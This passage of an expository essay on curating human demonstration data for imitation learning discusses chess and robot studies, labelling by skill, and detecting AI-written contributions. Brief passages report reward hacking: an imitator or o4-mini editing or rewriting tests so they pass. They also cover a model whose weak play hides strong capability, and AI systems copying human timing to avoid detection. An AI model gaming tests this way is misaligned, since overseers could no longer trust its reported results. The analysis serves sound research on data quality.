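They also trained two smaller models on the same games, including the hurried moves, and gave only one of them the clock as input. In positions where players were nearly out of time, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the model with the clock 11.4% and the model without it 9.5%. The model without the clock played too well under time pressure and too badly when players had plenty of time, because it had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play.

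Keeping all the data doesn't guarantee that the imitator will behave like a human, because the data must also include what the person was reacting to. For example, an imitator trained on a log of software repairs that leaves out the deadline would blend careful and rushed work.

### What happens to variety

Filtering usually leaves fewer ways of doing a task in the data. If one programmer in twenty rewrites faulty functions from scratch, and the developer keeps data from ten programmers chosen for unrelated reasons, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has this habit. Filtering by episode instead would keep the habit as long as it sometimes worked.

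Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured when variety helps a robot. For each demonstration, they take the path of the robot's hand toward its target, then shift, turn and rescale it so that only the shape remains. Their score for a set of demonstrations is

H = ln(effective number of independent kinds of variation) + ln(total spread).

In simulation, a planning program produced demonstrations in which the hand passed through a point on a circle above the target. Nearly straight descents scored 2.90. Wide detours from any direction scored 3.67, so the number of kinds of variation multiplied by the spread had roughly doubled. Equally wide detours that always came from one direction scored only 3.00 because they were consistent.

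Success tended to rise with variety in the demonstrations and then fall. With too little variety, the robot can't handle an object that is slightly out of place. With too much, it learns several incompatible ways of reaching the target and may mix them. The best level of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations. A model already trained on a broad range of other robot data did worse with every increase in variety.

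Three people recorded demonstrations on a real robot at five levels of variety, with 100 demonstrations per setting. Success at stacking cubes peaked at a variety score of about 3.3. Success fell steadily as variety rose in two easier tasks, putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer.

A filter that narrows behavior is thus most likely to help when data are plentiful, the task is easy or the model already has relevant training. It is most likely to hurt when a model starts from scratch on a hard task with few recordings. These results concern the robot's success, however, and a developer who filters the data to maximize success may keep less variety than people show.

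Removing smaller pieces preserves some of the variety. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, divide each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine. Their method first finds the demonstrations that agree with the majority, then drops the subtasks that differ most from them. For the simulated tasks, they combined an expert's demonstrations with those of five people who had no technical background and made mistakes naturally.

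| Training data | Simulation, average success | Real robot, full task |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 65% | 15% |
| Only the demonstrations known to be good | 71% | 15% |
| Whole demonstrations dropped by an automatic method | 71% | 45% |
| Only the worst subtasks dropped | 73% | 70% |

In simulation, dropping subtasks gains only 2 points over dropping whole demonstrations, which is within the spread between runs. The gain is much larger on the real robot, but two of the researchers staged the mistakes there for safety reasons. On the simulated Square task, dropping more or fewer than 40 subtasks lowered success.

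Within a subtask, one person performed each kept stretch from beginning to end. Across subtasks, the imitator may combine one person's start with another's finish. The method also depends on most demonstrations being good. In a test where people lifted a pot by either handle, the stage that compares whole demonstrations rejected all 20 bad ones and accepted both handles. But each handle had 20 demonstrations, so the test doesn't show whether a technique used by one person in twenty would be kept.

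Selecting the best parts of human work also conflicts with how people work. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people settle for an acceptable result on a hard task instead of the best one. A novice may be content to land a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, as long as it doesn't crash. The paper's method tries to do at least as well as the person on every measured cost, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. The paper proves that the person would then accept the result, whatever positive weights they give the costs.

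This aims for behavior that is acceptable to people rather than behavior like theirs, and the proof covers only the costs that somebody measures. If a developer measured only failing tests and minutes spent, editing a test so that it passes would beat most honest repairs on both.

### Labels in place of deletion

A developer can also keep all the data, label it by quality or skill, and request a particular label when using the model. Decision Transformers do this with returns, while ILEED estimates each demonstrator's quality instead of requiring a label. Maia-2 is a good test case because it can be compared with the original Maia models, which were trained on split data.

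Tang and colleagues trained a version of Maia-2, a single model that uses rating labels, on the same source games as the original models. It predicted 52.7% of moves, averaged over the three groups of players, while the best single-band model predicted 51.4%. With more games, 9.1 billion positions in total, Maia-2 reached 53.3%. The labelled model also matched or slightly beat the single-band models in the groups they suited best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling games instead of deleting them, because Maia-2 has a different design and could also use games between players of different strength. When Tang and colleagues removed the component that combines ratings with the position, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.8%.

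The labels also made the model's predictions more consistent across skill levels. In 27% of positions, Maia-2 gave the correct move a steadily higher probability as the rating rose. The separate models did so in about 1%, because each was trained independently.

Labels let a developer change the mix of people in the data and still recover the original mix. Most Lichess games involve players of middling strength, so Monroe and colleagues resampled the games to train Maia-3 on all skill levels equally often. The resampled data no longer match the population, but anyone who knows how common each rating is can have the model imitate players at ratings in those proportions.

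### Which label to request

The developer now has to decide which label to request. If the label records only whether the tests passed, requesting a pass has the same effect as deleting the failures, so the imitator edits tests more often than people did. In the ten-person example, requesting the expert's style would produce no edited tests. Labels preserve the information in failed attempts, but their usefulness depends on the judgment used in labeling.

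*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model trained on 91 million games labeled with both players' ratings. The level to request was easy to choose, and in most tests it was the opponent's. Over 7,483 games with 2,412 people, Allie's strength differed from the requested level by an average of only 49 rating points. This result also depended on Allie looking ahead at possible moves, with more searching where a person would think longer. Versions without this search matched their opponents much less closely.

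A user can also ask for a label that no person in the data has. Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line between 0 and 5,000, although the strongest people are rated about 3,000. A user could therefore request 4,000. The model would then be extrapolating, and there is no human play at that level to compare it with.

Low-quality labels raise another problem, because the model's internal state may contain information that its moves don't reflect. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when asked to play at the lowest level but finds the best move at higher levels. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy on average, regardless of the requested level. Retraining only the final layer, 8.2% of the model, raised the share of best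 moves at the lowest level from 14.4% to 82.8%. This recovery is less surprising than the figures suggest, because the model could already solve these positions at a higher level.

The label made the model play weakly, but the model could still play well. A model trained on edited tests with an accurate "cheated" label may likewise still be able to edit tests, and an unusual prompt could bring the behavior out. None of the chess studies tested this, but deleting the edited tests from the training data would reduce that risk, at least if the model didn't learn to edit tests elsewhere.

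### Whether the contributor is human

A demonstrator who pastes in answers from a language model supplies actions that no person chose. An outcome filter keeps them if they pass, a step reviewer accepts them if they look sensible, and the demonstrator may rank near the top on a skill test taken at home. Attention checks, which test only whether somebody has read the instructions, don't help much because a language model can pass them too. The pasted work can also include cheating by the model, such as rewriting tests, which o4-mini did in Countdown-Code.

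Chess websites face the same problem when players consult an engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg treat their data as almost entirely human because Lichess is known for its measures to remove cheaters, but they don't report an independent check.

A single chess move can't show whether a player or an engine chose it, because honest players often choose the engine's move. Stockfish's preferred move matched about 41% of the moves by players in the 1900 rating band. Someone who follows the engine throughout a long game stands out, because honest players don't match it move after move.

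The same reasoning applies to written answers. In an invented example, one contributor in ten uses a language model for every answer, and each person submits 20 answers. A detector flags 60% of AI-written answers and 5% of human ones. If the developer deletes each flagged answer, the AI-written share falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the developer instead excludes everyone with six or more flagged answers, the share falls to about 0.02%, and only about one honest person in 3,000 is wrongly excluded.

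That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but an honest person with a stiff, formal style may trigger it repeatedly. Checking by person also often misses occasional use. A contributor who uses a language model for a quarter of their answers would stay below six flags about 84% of the time.

Recordings give a developer more to compare than finished answers do. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that reliably identified chess players from a few games. A developer could similarly compare each person's home recordings with a session recorded under supervision. A sudden change in habits would be a reason to ask questions, though people also work differently when somebody is watching.

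Timing is also useful evidence of whether a person did the work, but a good imitator can reproduce human timing. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, players nearly out of time moved after 1.2 seconds on average. Their model without a clock predicted 3.1 seconds, and they note that a program pausing that long would be easy to recognize. Their model with a clock predicted 1.3 seconds. Statistics from the recordings may be of very little help in detecting an AI system built to copy human habits, so the developer would have to verify in some other way that a person is doing the work.
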